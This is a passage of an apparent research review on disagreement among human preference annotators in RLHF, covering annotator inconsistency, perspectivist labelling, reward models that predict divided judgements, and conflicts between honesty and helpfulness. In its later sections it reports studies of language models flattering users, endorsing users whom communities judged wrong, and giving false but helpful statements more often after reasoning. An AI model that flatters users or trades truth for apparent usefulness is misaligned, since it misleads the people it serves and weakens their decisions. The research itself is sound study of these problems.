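Zhang and colleagues assume that annotators have preferences and ask why they differ. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. People with no opinion still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others make up their minds on the spot, and their answer depends on what the question brings to mind.

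Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first person had no preference, while the second could reasonably see the answer as either balanced or evasive.

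Researchers found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for an identical prompt and answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the lack of any preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. This sorting depends on their own view of what a person could sensibly have a preference about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as showing no preference because they couldn't think of one that would explain the differing scores.

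It is hard to say how common such reversals are. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of those 136 involved the same prompt and the same answer, so in the rest, people may have been scoring different answers. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but far more pairs, the rate was 54.9%.

### Testing the 18.6% figure

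The paper's main result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If that is right, a large share of majority labels depends on these annotators.

The figure comes from a different dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues split these people at the median of an inconsistency measure. They then repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took the majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful.

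Samples from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different verdict from samples drawn from everyone on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and samples from the less consistent half did so on 11. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to add these together, for a total of 28 prompts. The filter also removes half of the annotators, not just the worst. Removing a random half would flip some verdicts on borderline prompts, which PluriHarms deliberately contains in large numbers, and the paper doesn't report how many would flip.

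The inconsistency measure has a bigger problem, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead measured how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation expected from grouping that person's ratings at random. They treat a ratio near 0 as consistent and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

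The ratio partly measures whether people judge by theme or by individual prompt. Suppose Priya rates all five prompts about children at 90 and all five about finance at 20. Her ratio is 0. Daniel judges each prompt on its details and rates the five prompts in each theme 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. His ratio is about 1, even though he might give the same ratings next week. Daniel may well be the more careful judge, since Li, Mire and colleagues chose prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful.

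Annotators with higher ratios also rated prompts as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65), and the more and less consistent halves differed by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a permissive bias in unstable judgements. But a filter that removes the less consistent half also removes many of the people who see less harm in these prompts, whose view a developer might want to know about. Without repeat ratings, the data fit both a bias from unstable judgement and a real difference in values.

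The filter probably wouldn't remove any one demographic group, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics, personality measures and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. But it could still remove a viewpoint, because people with the same background often disagree about harm. In Li, Mire and colleagues' analysis, such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits.

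Repeat labels are worth collecting despite these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot some people who answer at random but not to rank the others. Someone whose true rate of self-agreement is 80% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats. Using the repeats to estimate how much noise the dataset contains would be safer than using them to decide whose labels to delete. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether deleting labels on this basis produces better reward models.

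### Telling a value from a stable mistake

Repeated judgments remove noise, but the disagreement that remains is still a mixture of error and differences in values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation within these sources. A model can learn any systematic variation, including a systematic mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency checks miss people who interpret "helpful" differently but apply their own interpretation consistently, for example as informative, emotionally supportive or practical.

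Annotators' written reasons can help distinguish error from a difference in values. If two annotators always prefer the confident guess about the village school, one might write "the user asked for a date", which is a view about helpfulness, and the other "1887 is correct", which is a factual mistake. One version of the method in Parappan and Henao's *Labels have Human Values* (2026) groups labels whose reasons have similar meanings, then trains a model to make reliable predictions for each group. It doesn't check whether the reasons are true, so labels justified by "it sounds sure, so it must be right" could form their own group.

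A more direct test would be to give people the missing information and ask them again. None of these studies did this for honesty and helpfulness, but the results would be easy to interpret.

| What the judge does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Changes their choice with no new information | Random error, or no firm preference |
| Changes it only after learning the facts | Factual mistake |
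| Changes it only after reading a clearer definition | Different reading of the rubric |
| Never changes it | Different priorities, or a stubborn bias |

Some people would change their answer just to please the researcher, so a control group should receive irrelevant information before the second question.

In datasets like UltraFeedback, an honesty label mostly concerns whether an answer's confidence fits the facts, so judges who know the facts and share a definition should have little to disagree about. They can still disagree about helpfulness. For example, two judges who both know that 1887 is a guess can disagree about whether a user in a hurry would prefer that guess to a list of archives.

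## Should the disagreement be kept in the data?

When two well-informed judges disagree about helpfulness, a dataset that stores only one label loses one of their views. Perspectivists think datasets should keep both. Their argument is strong for helpfulness but much weaker for honesty, so whether to keep a disagreement depends on which of the two the judges were assessing.

### The argument for keeping every label

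The perspectivist argument has four steps.

1. Some items have no single correct label.
2. When people label such an item differently, their labels tell us something about the item or about the people.
3. Merging the labels throws this information away and favours the majority.
4. Developers should therefore publish every person's labels and build models that learn from them.

Aroyo and Welty made an early version of this argument in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They asked crowdworkers how two highlighted terms in a medical sentence were related. For one sentence, all 13 workers chose the same relation. For another, 12 choices were spread across five options, including "none" and "other". A single label per sentence would hide that the first sentence is clear and the second is vague.

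In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates plausible differences between labels from errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers the word "variation" for the plausible ones, because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all be right. Plank also urges developers to publish individual labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation and used the term "consensus trap" for the habit of treating disagreement as noise.

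Some perspectivists accept merging labels. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak and a strong version of perspectivism. In the weak version, researchers collect many labels per item and then combine them into one, perhaps giving reliable people more weight. In the strong version, they keep all the labels during training and evaluation.

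Merging the judges' labels can change whether a response pair appears to conflict. Suppose three judges compare answers D and E on both criteria for each of two prompts. Each cell lists the more helpful answer first, then the more honest one.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | D, D | D, E |
| Judge 2 | E, E | E, D |
| Judge 3 | D, E | D, D |
| **Majority** | **D, E** | **D, D** |

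On prompt 1, only one judge thinks that helpfulness and honesty favour different answers, but the majority labels show a conflict. On prompt 2, two of the three judges see a conflict, but the majority labels show none. A conflict rate calculated from merged labels can therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which individual judges saw a conflict.

Perspectivists usually defend their approach by its results, such as better predictions. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that human variation is worth preserving for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself"). Annotators who weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently are expressing their values, so on this view developers should keep minority labels even if they don't make a model more accurate. Many of the paper's supporting reasons are practical, though, such as that language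 models can influence people's decisions and political beliefs. Xu and colleagues also accept that developers should reduce errors caused by carelessness or misread instructions. Their argument therefore supports keeping a label only if it expresses a value, and we often can't tell whether it does.

### Does the question have one correct answer?

We can ask at least three questions about an answer to the village school prompt. Is the date correct? Does the answer express the right amount of confidence? Does it help this user?

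The date is the worst case for perspectivism. If the school opened in 1902, "1887" is false however many judges accept it. Plank agrees that it makes sense to assume one truth when most people give the same answer, as they do about the capital of Italy. Aroyo and Welty, however, claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their evidence doesn't support this, because it is about what a sentence expresses, which can be vague even when the medical facts are definite. They also report that the crowd's labels were 81% accurate and the experts' 79%, figures that would be meaningless if no label were correct.

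*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) points out that people also disagree on tasks usually considered objective. Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of only 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides, and their spectrum from subjective to objective questions closely follows how much raters agree. But low agreement can also mean that a question is hard, so it doesn't show that a slide has no correct grade.

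Some factual questions seem to have two right answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, dates from 1963. The question is ambiguous, with one correct answer for each reading, and a reply that explains both dates is correct under either reading.

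Whether an answer expresses the right amount of confidence is partly a matter of fact. If a model is right about 60% of the time on similar questions, "certainly" is too strong. But readers differ over what "probably" means, and some take "I think" as politeness. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) has a category for tasks like this, which guidelines can define well but on which people can still reasonably disagree. A rubric could settle much of the disagreement by stating, for example, that "probably" means a chance of 60% to 80%. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) calls disagreement resolvable if better design can reduce it, and most disagreement about confidence is probably resolvable in this sense.

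The wording of the question also matters. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which people were less willing to say that something broke a rule, such as a dress code, than to say that it had the features the rule forbids. Judges who agree that an answer sounds more certain than the evidence allows might likewise give it different honesty labels, because only some of them are willing to call it dishonest.

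The case for perspectivism is strongest for helpfulness. Someone who wants a plausible date for a short story may be happy with 1887, but a local historian needs the archive. If the prompt doesn't show who is asking, neither helpfulness label is wrong. Kraus and Kroll expect a range of valid labels when a task requires people to draw on their own experiences and beliefs.

Even so, annotators are guessing what the user needs, and one answer may well be best for any particular user. Fleisig and colleagues note that annotators usually get very little context, and cite a survey in which over two-thirds of crowdworkers thought knowing a task's purpose would help. If the prompt mentioned a local history book, much of the disagreement might disappear. Divided helpfulness labels may therefore show that different users need different answers, even if each user has a clear best answer.

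### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

A dataset's creators can decide in advance how much disagreement they want. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive rubrics, under which annotators give their own beliefs, from prescriptive rubrics, under which they apply one specified belief.

They tested the difference by having three groups of 20 people label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions and reached a kappa of 0.20. The second applied detailed criteria and reached 0.78. A control group was asked the same question as the second group, whether a post met "the criteria for hate speech", but had only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15. The higher agreement evidently came from the detailed criteria rather than the wording of the question.

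Which kind of rubric is better depends on what the labels are for. A social media company needs labels that follow its content policy, while a researcher who studies opinions about hate speech needs labels that record those opinions. Röttger and colleagues object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the labels neither describe people's beliefs properly nor apply one belief consistently. An unexplained instruction to pick "the more helpful answer" has this fault.

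Honesty labels should follow a detailed rubric, so that when annotators disagree, someone checks the facts or fixes the rubric. Helpfulness labels can instead record annotators' opinions, provided the annotators know as much about the user as the model did.

A detailed rule can still be a bad one. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who sought high agreement about violence on television and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Aroyo and Welty complain that precise guidelines force people to make choices they may not believe in.

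### The same scores with different weights

As the village school answers showed, people who agree on every score can still prefer different answers if their priorities differ. Individual labels can reveal those priorities. Suppose someone gives helpfulness a weight of w and honesty a weight of 1 − w. When one answer is more helpful and the other more honest, this person prefers the more helpful one if

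$$w>\frac{\text{honesty lead}}{\text{honesty lead}+\text{helpfulness lead}}$$

In the village school pair, the confident guess scores three points higher than "I don't know" on helpfulness and three points lower on honesty, so the threshold is 1/2. In another pair, the more helpful answer might score two points higher on helpfulness and one point lower on honesty, which gives a threshold of 1/3. Someone who chooses the more honest answer in the first pair and the more helpful answer in the second must give helpfulness a weight between 1/3 and 1/2.

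Each further choice by the same person narrows the range of weights they might give helpfulness. A majority vote on the village school pair shows only whether most people give helpfulness more than half the weight. The labels must record which answer each person prefers overall, since separate scores for honesty and helpfulness don't show how much weight they give to each quality.

The calculation works only if the scores are right, because a judge who mistakes the guess for a fact will look like someone who cares little about honesty.

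### When errors pass as perspectives

A developer who keeps every label also keeps the mistakes. Kraus and Kroll make this objection to the view that no annotator's response to a subjective task is more correct than another. In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) criticises perspectivism partly by examining its concept of truth and partly by considering annotation as managed work. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey, cites Valette's paper for the point that poor working conditions can make annotators less consistent, which may inflate disagreement on fine-grained scales. It also cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

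Researchers can check workers without requiring them to agree on everything. Fleisig and colleagues recommend control items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree about them. These catch carelessness, but not sincere mistakes, such as believing that a confident tone is a sign of honesty.

Aroyo and Welty classify workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at finding poor workers. But this rule keeps any mistake that several people share, and it could remove the one annotator who knows the right answer. Basile and colleagues list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem, and ask when it is possible at all. Repeat labels and corrected facts can help distinguish them, but few preference datasets include either.

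A more modest reply is that publishing a label doesn't commit anyone to believing it. Researchers can merge individual labels later, perhaps with a better method, but they can't recover them from a majority vote. Xu and colleagues point out that HelpSteer2's developers first published average scores and later added the individual ones. This is a convincing argument for publishing individual labels for honesty as well as helpfulness, but not for training a model on all of them as if they were equally good.

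### How models learn from divided labels

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on the label distribution, meaning the share of people who chose each answer. Suppose seven of ten people prefer A to B. A developer can include the pair ten times, with seven labels for A and three for B. If p is the model's predicted chance that a person prefers A, the loss on these copies is

$$-7\log p-3\log(1-p)$$

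which is lowest at p = 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score should then be higher than B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Majority voting would replace the three labels for B with labels for A, and training would push the gap as wide as possible.

The distribution shows how many judges were in the minority but not who they were. With only one vote per judge, it also can't distinguish a slight preference shared by all the judges from a split between two groups with firm opposing views. The minority may also have no effect on the finished assistant. If a developer trains the assistant to give the highest-scoring answer, it will learn to give everyone the answer the majority preferred.

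A per-annotator model predicts each person's label separately. In one design, a shared network processes the text and feeds a separate output layer for each annotator, which learns only from that person's labels. Another design represents each annotator by a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which a single output layer combines with the text. Annotators with similar embeddings get similar predictions, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's. According to *Beyond Consensus*, the embedding design scales better to thousands of annotators who each label only a few items.

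Reward models can also predict a range of scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a mean score μ and a variance σ², which measures how much people's scores for it differ. If the scores for A and B follow bell curves and vary independently, the share of people who prefer A is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a share of a bell curve. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, 92% of people prefer A. If both standard deviations are 2, only 64% do. A reward model that gives only the mean would show the same one-point gap in both cases.

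A mean and variance still can't show whether people split into two groups. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to train another type of model, which predicts the probability of each possible score. It can therefore represent one group that scores an answer 1 and another that scores it 5. It was better at finding the pairs that divided people than the models that predict a mean and variance.

| What the model learns | What it preserves | Main weakness |
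|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The most popular choice | Ignores the minority |
| Label distribution | The share of people behind each choice | Doesn't show who disagrees |
| Per-annotator predictions | Each person's pattern of choices | Needs enough labels from each person |
| Distribution of rewards | How widely scores for an answer vary | Can mistake careless scoring for division |

Developers may not need these methods for every pair. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) found that training models to detect subjectivity directly worked best for flagging arguments that people could reasonably interpret differently. A similar model could pick out the response pairs that deserve more labels.

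Tests of these models also have to measure how well they reproduce disagreement. Plank complained in 2022 that most papers with new methods still tested them against a single correct label. The Learning with Disagreements competitions use other measures, which *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes. One adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of annotators choosing each label. If a model predicts a 70/30 split and people split 60/40, the total is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Another measures how often a model gets individual annotators' labels wrong.

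### Few labels and unusual people

Most preference datasets have too few labels per pair to show a distribution accurately. MultiPref has four. If 70% of people would choose A, four people chosen at random will produce a tie or a majority for B 35% of the time. Röttger and colleagues think a representative distribution requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. They mention a study that recruited 641 annotators but covered only 15 examples.

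Per-annotator models get around this by borrowing information from other people. In a simple version, the estimate for a person with n labels is

$$\frac{n}{n+k}\times\text{own average}+\frac{k}{n+k}\times\text{everyone's average}$$

The constant k is larger when individual labels are noisy or when people differ little from each other. Suppose k is 5 and the average helpfulness score for hedged answers is 3.5 across all people but 1.5 for Leila. After five labels, the model's estimate for Leila is 2.5, one point too high if 1.5 is her real view. After 45 labels, it is 1.7. For someone whose own average is 3.4, the estimate after five labels is 3.45. Borrowing from other people's labels therefore works well for typical people but badly for those with unusual views, which perspectivists most want to preserve.

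Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, looked for this pattern in 46 English datasets on topics such as hate speech, politeness and sentiment. They trained 15 algorithms on most of the ratings and tested them on the rest. They measured error as the squared difference between prediction and rating, divided by the square of the scale's range.

The algorithms were worse at predicting people who disagreed with others. The error was 0.025 higher for each additional standard deviation of disagreement. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error from 25 points to about 30. The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference, which the researchers had not expected. But they didn't retrain the algorithms with fewer labels, so the result doesn't show that extra labels from the same person would be useless.

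Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that the algorithms tend to be biased towards people with popular opinions. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, because someone who answers at random will often disagree with others and is impossible to predict. Having the same people label the same items again would help separate the two explanations.

The researchers also suggest that dataset creators who want high performance should write guidelines that increase agreement. That is reasonable advice for honesty, but for helpfulness, such guidelines could improve predictions by removing the differences the models are supposed to learn.

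### One answer for people who disagree

An assistant usually has to give a user one answer, no matter how many views the data contain. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that researchers can judge that answer only by how similar it is to the majority label.

Xu and colleagues reply with an analogy to courts. A divided court issues one binding ruling but also publishes the dissenting opinions, which later courts can use. A developer could likewise choose one behaviour and record who disagreed and why. That record would help the developer revise the rubric, but it wouldn't help a user who needed a different answer today. A model that users can steer towards their own priorities would help such users more.

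People who prefer different answers may still accept the same one. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge answers to 107 prompts about local issues such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged three answers to each prompt and could mark any number as acceptable. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. On each of these prompts, a developer who kept only one winner would discard at least one answer that a majority accepted.

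The 79% is about what we would expect from people who accept most answers, even if they share no view about which ones are good. Participants accepted answers in 625 of 963 ratings, or 65%. If each rating were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, an answer would get majority support 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have at least two such answers. By a stricter count, all three people accepted more than one answer on 21% of prompts, compared with 18% for independent draws, and that difference could easily be chance.

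Chua and colleagues also argue that choosing one winner makes some answers look more popular than they are. The answers labelled A won on 57 prompts, those labelled B on 36 and those labelled C on 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so the rule for breaking ties probably explains much of A's lead.

The study's method of asking about each answer separately is still useful. It would show whether a person accepts the confident guess, the bare "I don't know", both or neither, while a forced choice may show only which one they dislike less. If most people also accept the answer that explains how to find the date, a developer can train on that answer without deciding whose priorities are right. We don't know how often this would work. Chua and colleagues didn't ask participants to rank the answers, so their results can't show how often people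 with opposite rankings accept the same one.

### What to do with one divided pair

Suppose ten people compare the confident guess with the answer that explains how to find the date.

| Number of people | More helpful | More honest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Confident guess | How to find the date |
| 4 | How to find the date | How to find the date |
| 2 | Confident guess | Confident guess |

If a developer merges the labels by majority vote, the guess wins on helpfulness, six votes to four, and loses on honesty, eight to two. The dataset would then show a conflict between helpfulness and honesty but omit that some judges saw none.

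A strong perspectivist would keep all 20 labels. A model trained on them would learn that people split 60/40 on helpfulness and 80/20 on honesty, or would learn to predict each of the ten people separately. The labels would show that four of the ten saw a conflict, but they would also include two votes for an invented date as the more honest answer.

Someone who accepts the perspectivist argument only for helpfulness would go back to those two people, explain that the model had no reliable information about the date, and ask them about honesty again. If they changed their minds, all ten would agree on honesty. Honesty and helpfulness would then conflict for the six people who find the guess more helpful, but not for the other four. The 60/40 split on helpfulness would stay in the data, preferably with a note of what each person thought the user needed.

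## Which conflicts would remain with perfect judges?

Correcting the labels wouldn't change the preference of the six people who find the confident guess more helpful. They know the date is invented and want it anyway, but an honest assistant can't state it as fact. However, they compared only two answers, and a third could explain that nobody has confirmed the date and offer 1887 as a plausible placeholder. That would suit someone writing a short story just as well, so only a user who objects to the caveat itself would still prefer the guess.

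Even with perfect labels, a recorded conflict is unavoidable only if no other possible answer would resolve it. This is most likely for prompts where the most useful or welcome answer simplifies the truth, speculates or flatters.

### Rounding and leaving things out

If you ask a stranger the time at 3:12, you will probably hear "ten past three". That is literally false but easier to use. People tend to give the exact time if you are setting a watch. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, use this example to introduce a model of a speaker who weighs truth against usefulness:

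$$U=\lambda\,U_{\text{helpful}}+(1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{honest}}$$

The honesty term is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The helpfulness term is the value of the choice the listener can be expected to make after hearing it. A speaker cares only about truth when λ = 0 and only about the listener's choice when λ = 1. Speakers are more likely to make statements with a higher U, but they don't always pick the highest.

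To measure λ, the researchers had language models play a guide who helps tourists choose mushrooms. Each colour and pattern has a value, and a mushroom is worth the sum of the two. Only the guide knows these values. The guide can state one value, such as "Spots are +1", and the tourist then picks one of three mushrooms. The true values determine both honesty and helpfulness, so no fallible judge is involved.

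In one of the paper's examples, red is worth 0 and the guide must either claim "Red is +1" or stay silent. The claim is false, but it makes the tourist less likely to pick a bad blue mushroom. Suppose the three mushrooms are a spotted red one worth 1, a solid red one worth 0 and a striped blue one worth −3. Suppose the tourist assumes any unmentioned feature is worth 0 and usually picks the mushroom that seems best (a sensitivity of 3 in the paper's listener formula).

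| What the guide does | True? | Average value of the tourist's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | – | −0.67 |
| "Red is +1" | no | 0.41 |
| "Spots are +1" | yes | 0.77 |
| "Spots are +2" | no | 0.99 |

If silence scores 0 for honesty, a guide with only the first two options should make the false claim when λ is above 0.48. But "Spots are +1" is both true and more helpful, so the conflict disappears if the guide is allowed to say it.

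A smaller conflict remains, because exaggerating the value of spots makes the tourist even more likely to pick the right mushroom. Only a guide with λ above 0.90 should prefer to exaggerate. This conflict depends on the rule that the guide may state only one value. Without that rule, the guide could say "Pick the spotted red one", which would be honest and at least as useful.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They tested seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and open models from Meta and Mistral. When choosing among 30 statements, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and generally helpful. When it could only endorse a given statement or stay silent, GPT-4 Turbo refused to endorse false statements, however useful, unless the prompt told it to focus on helpfulness. In an earlier version of the experiment, people were more willing to endorse a false statement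 the more helpful it was.

Training on human preferences made the Meta and Mistral models both more honest and more helpful in the 30-statement task. Asking models to reason before answering often made them less honest. For example, it raised the estimated λ of Mistral's chat model from 0.50 to 0.85. The false statements that models made after reasoning were also more often helpful.

Later studies have extended these older results without repeating the mushroom task. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) applies a related model of polite speech to feedback in socially sensitive situations, and compares how different kinds of training affect the trade-off. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models became more honest the longer they reasoned, the opposite of the effect in the mushroom task. Its tests include moral dilemmas in which honesty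 has a drawback, so the difference could come from the task as well as from newer models.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) gave eight newer models a payoff that conflicted with the interests of the person they were advising. Excluding one that often broke the required format, the models scored between 0.82 and 0.96 on a scale from 0 (their messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything). In theory, an adviser pursuing that payoff would have scored between 0.18 and 0.53. This suggests that current models lean strongly towards disclosure, although in this test a lie would have served the adviser rather than the user.

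Simplification rarely forces a conflict in ordinary chat, because an assistant can word its answer freely. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) points out that most models of polite speakers cover only a few fixed statements. A person asking the time could be told "just after ten past three", which is true and almost as short as the rounded answer. And if both people understand "ten past" as approximate, the rounded answer misleads nobody, and it counts as dishonest only because the formula is based on its literal meaning.

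Conversely, the formula never penalises omission. Suppose one of the mushrooms is blue with spots, and blue is worth −2. "Spots are +1" is still true, but it draws the tourist towards a mushroom worth −1. Liu and colleagues class this statement as honest but unhelpful. If honesty also required the guide not to mislead, the statement would be both dishonest and unhelpful, and there would be no conflict.

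### Speculating beyond the evidence

An answer can be more useful when it includes interpretation that the evidence doesn't fully support. Shen and colleagues give an example from a model with separate output layers for helpfulness and honesty. The model is given a passage and asked to use it to say what Real Madrid's president thinks about Ronaldo's contract. It interprets the president's remarks and speculates about Ronaldo's future when it uses the helpfulness layer, but reports only what the passage states when it uses the honesty layer.

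The two answers are in pair conflict if the reader values the interpretation. But an assistant can report the president's remarks, add what they might imply, and clearly label that part as speculation. Most readers would lose nothing by this, and they could judge the speculation for themselves. A conflict remains for a reader who wants a definite prediction that the passage can't support, though false certainty probably wouldn't serve that reader's interests.

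In the paper's contrasting example, a user asks how to scan files automatically for sensitive data such as credit card numbers. The helpfulness layer produces a usable script, but the script prints any card numbers on the screen, and the instructions include installing a module that already comes with Python. The honesty layer's script records only file names, and its answer includes a warning against storing the numbers. Here the more careful answer is also safer to use, and a blend of the two layers keeps the helpfulness layer's clearer presentation.

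Shen and colleagues found that helpfulness and honesty scores had a correlation of 0.715 across their evaluation set but disagreed in 24.2% of samples. If the scores followed a bell curve, that correlation alone would produce disagreement in 24.6% of samples, so a special class of conflicting prompts isn't needed to explain the figure. Some of the disagreements may also be errors, because the scores come from trained reward models.

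### Flattery

People often like hearing that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, by how often a model explicitly endorsed what the user had done. Eleven models did this about 50% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of Reddit forum disputes in which the community had decided that the user was in the wrong.

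One user asked whether it was okay to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts about a dispute. The Reddit community had sided against the writer in all four. Participants read an AI answer that either took the writer's side or agreed with the community. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

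| Effect of the flattering answers, compared with the critical ones | Written disputes | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three questions, about apologising, making things better and changing one's own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version of the study in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. It confirms that a single conversation with a sycophantic model can make people less willing to repair a conflict.

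If "helpful" means satisfying the user now, these experiments are good evidence that helpfulness conflicts with frank criticism, but weaker evidence that it conflicts with honesty. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the comparison model to call the user's behaviour unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever had happened. They had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so that verdict was often no more honest than the flattering one. There was also no neutral model, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from harsh criticism.

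The written disputes make a fairer comparison because the community had judged the writer to be wrong. But the flattering answers were GPT-4o's verdicts, and the critical answers were rewrites that reversed those verdicts. If the verdicts reflected GPT-4o's assessment, the flattering answers were mistaken but sincere.

The conflict with users' long-term interests is even less clear. Someone who has hurt a friend probably benefits from advice that leads to an apology, so honesty and helpfulness favour the same answer, but someone who did nothing wrong may have no reason to apologise. The researchers measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether their relationships improved. They did find that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, and this omission makes its advice a poor basis for a decision, whoever was at fault.

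A kind but frank answer could remove part of the conflict even for a user who wants to feel good now. The assistant could tell the park visitor that wanting to clean up was considerate, then explain that people are expected to take their rubbish home from parks without bins. In the written disputes, people were more inclined to use the model again after flattering answers, and a friendlier tone reduced this difference, although the reduction was only just statistically significant. The conflict remains unavoidable when only undeserved approval will satisfy the user, as with the novelist who has a weak manuscript.

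Preference labels from the users themselves might not show the conflict between honesty and helpfulness. Participants in the live chats described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. They also gave it higher scores for moral trust, which included being truthful and genuine. Such users would probably label the flattering answer both more helpful and more honest.

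### How often does a better answer exist?

The examples suggest that a better answer often removes the conflict, but they don't measure how often. Li and colleagues tried to generate such answers automatically for pairs whose labels conflict, using a four-step method.

1. Train one model for each objective, then blend the models' word predictions in different proportions to write a varied set of new answers.
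2. Have the blended models criticise each answer and rewrite it.
3. Keep a new answer only if its estimated reward is higher than that of both original answers on every objective. If several pass, keep the one with the highest average.
4. Train the models to prefer the new answer to both originals.

The last step avoids contradictory training signals from conflicting labels, because the new answer is supposed to be better on every objective. Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness on BeaverTails. Removing the filter in step 3 hurt results more than removing the rewriting in step 2, so most of the benefit seems to depend on picking the right answers. The method didn't help on pairs without a conflict.

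These gains are weak evidence that the conflicts were avoidable, because the new answers were both selected and scored using learned rewards. The filter used rewards derived from the models in step 1, and the final scores came from separate public reward models. On HelpSteer, the new answers scored 6% higher for correctness and 27% higher for verbosity than the better of the originals. But on BeaverTails, they scored on average about 12% lower for helpfulness than the originals labelled more helpful.

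That shouldn't have been possible if both sets of rewards were right, since every new answer had to beat both originals on helpfulness to pass the filter. At least one set must have been wrong about many of the answers. The method also hasn't been tried on honesty. Some reward models are biased against hedging, which could make the filter reject the answers that resolve a conflict.

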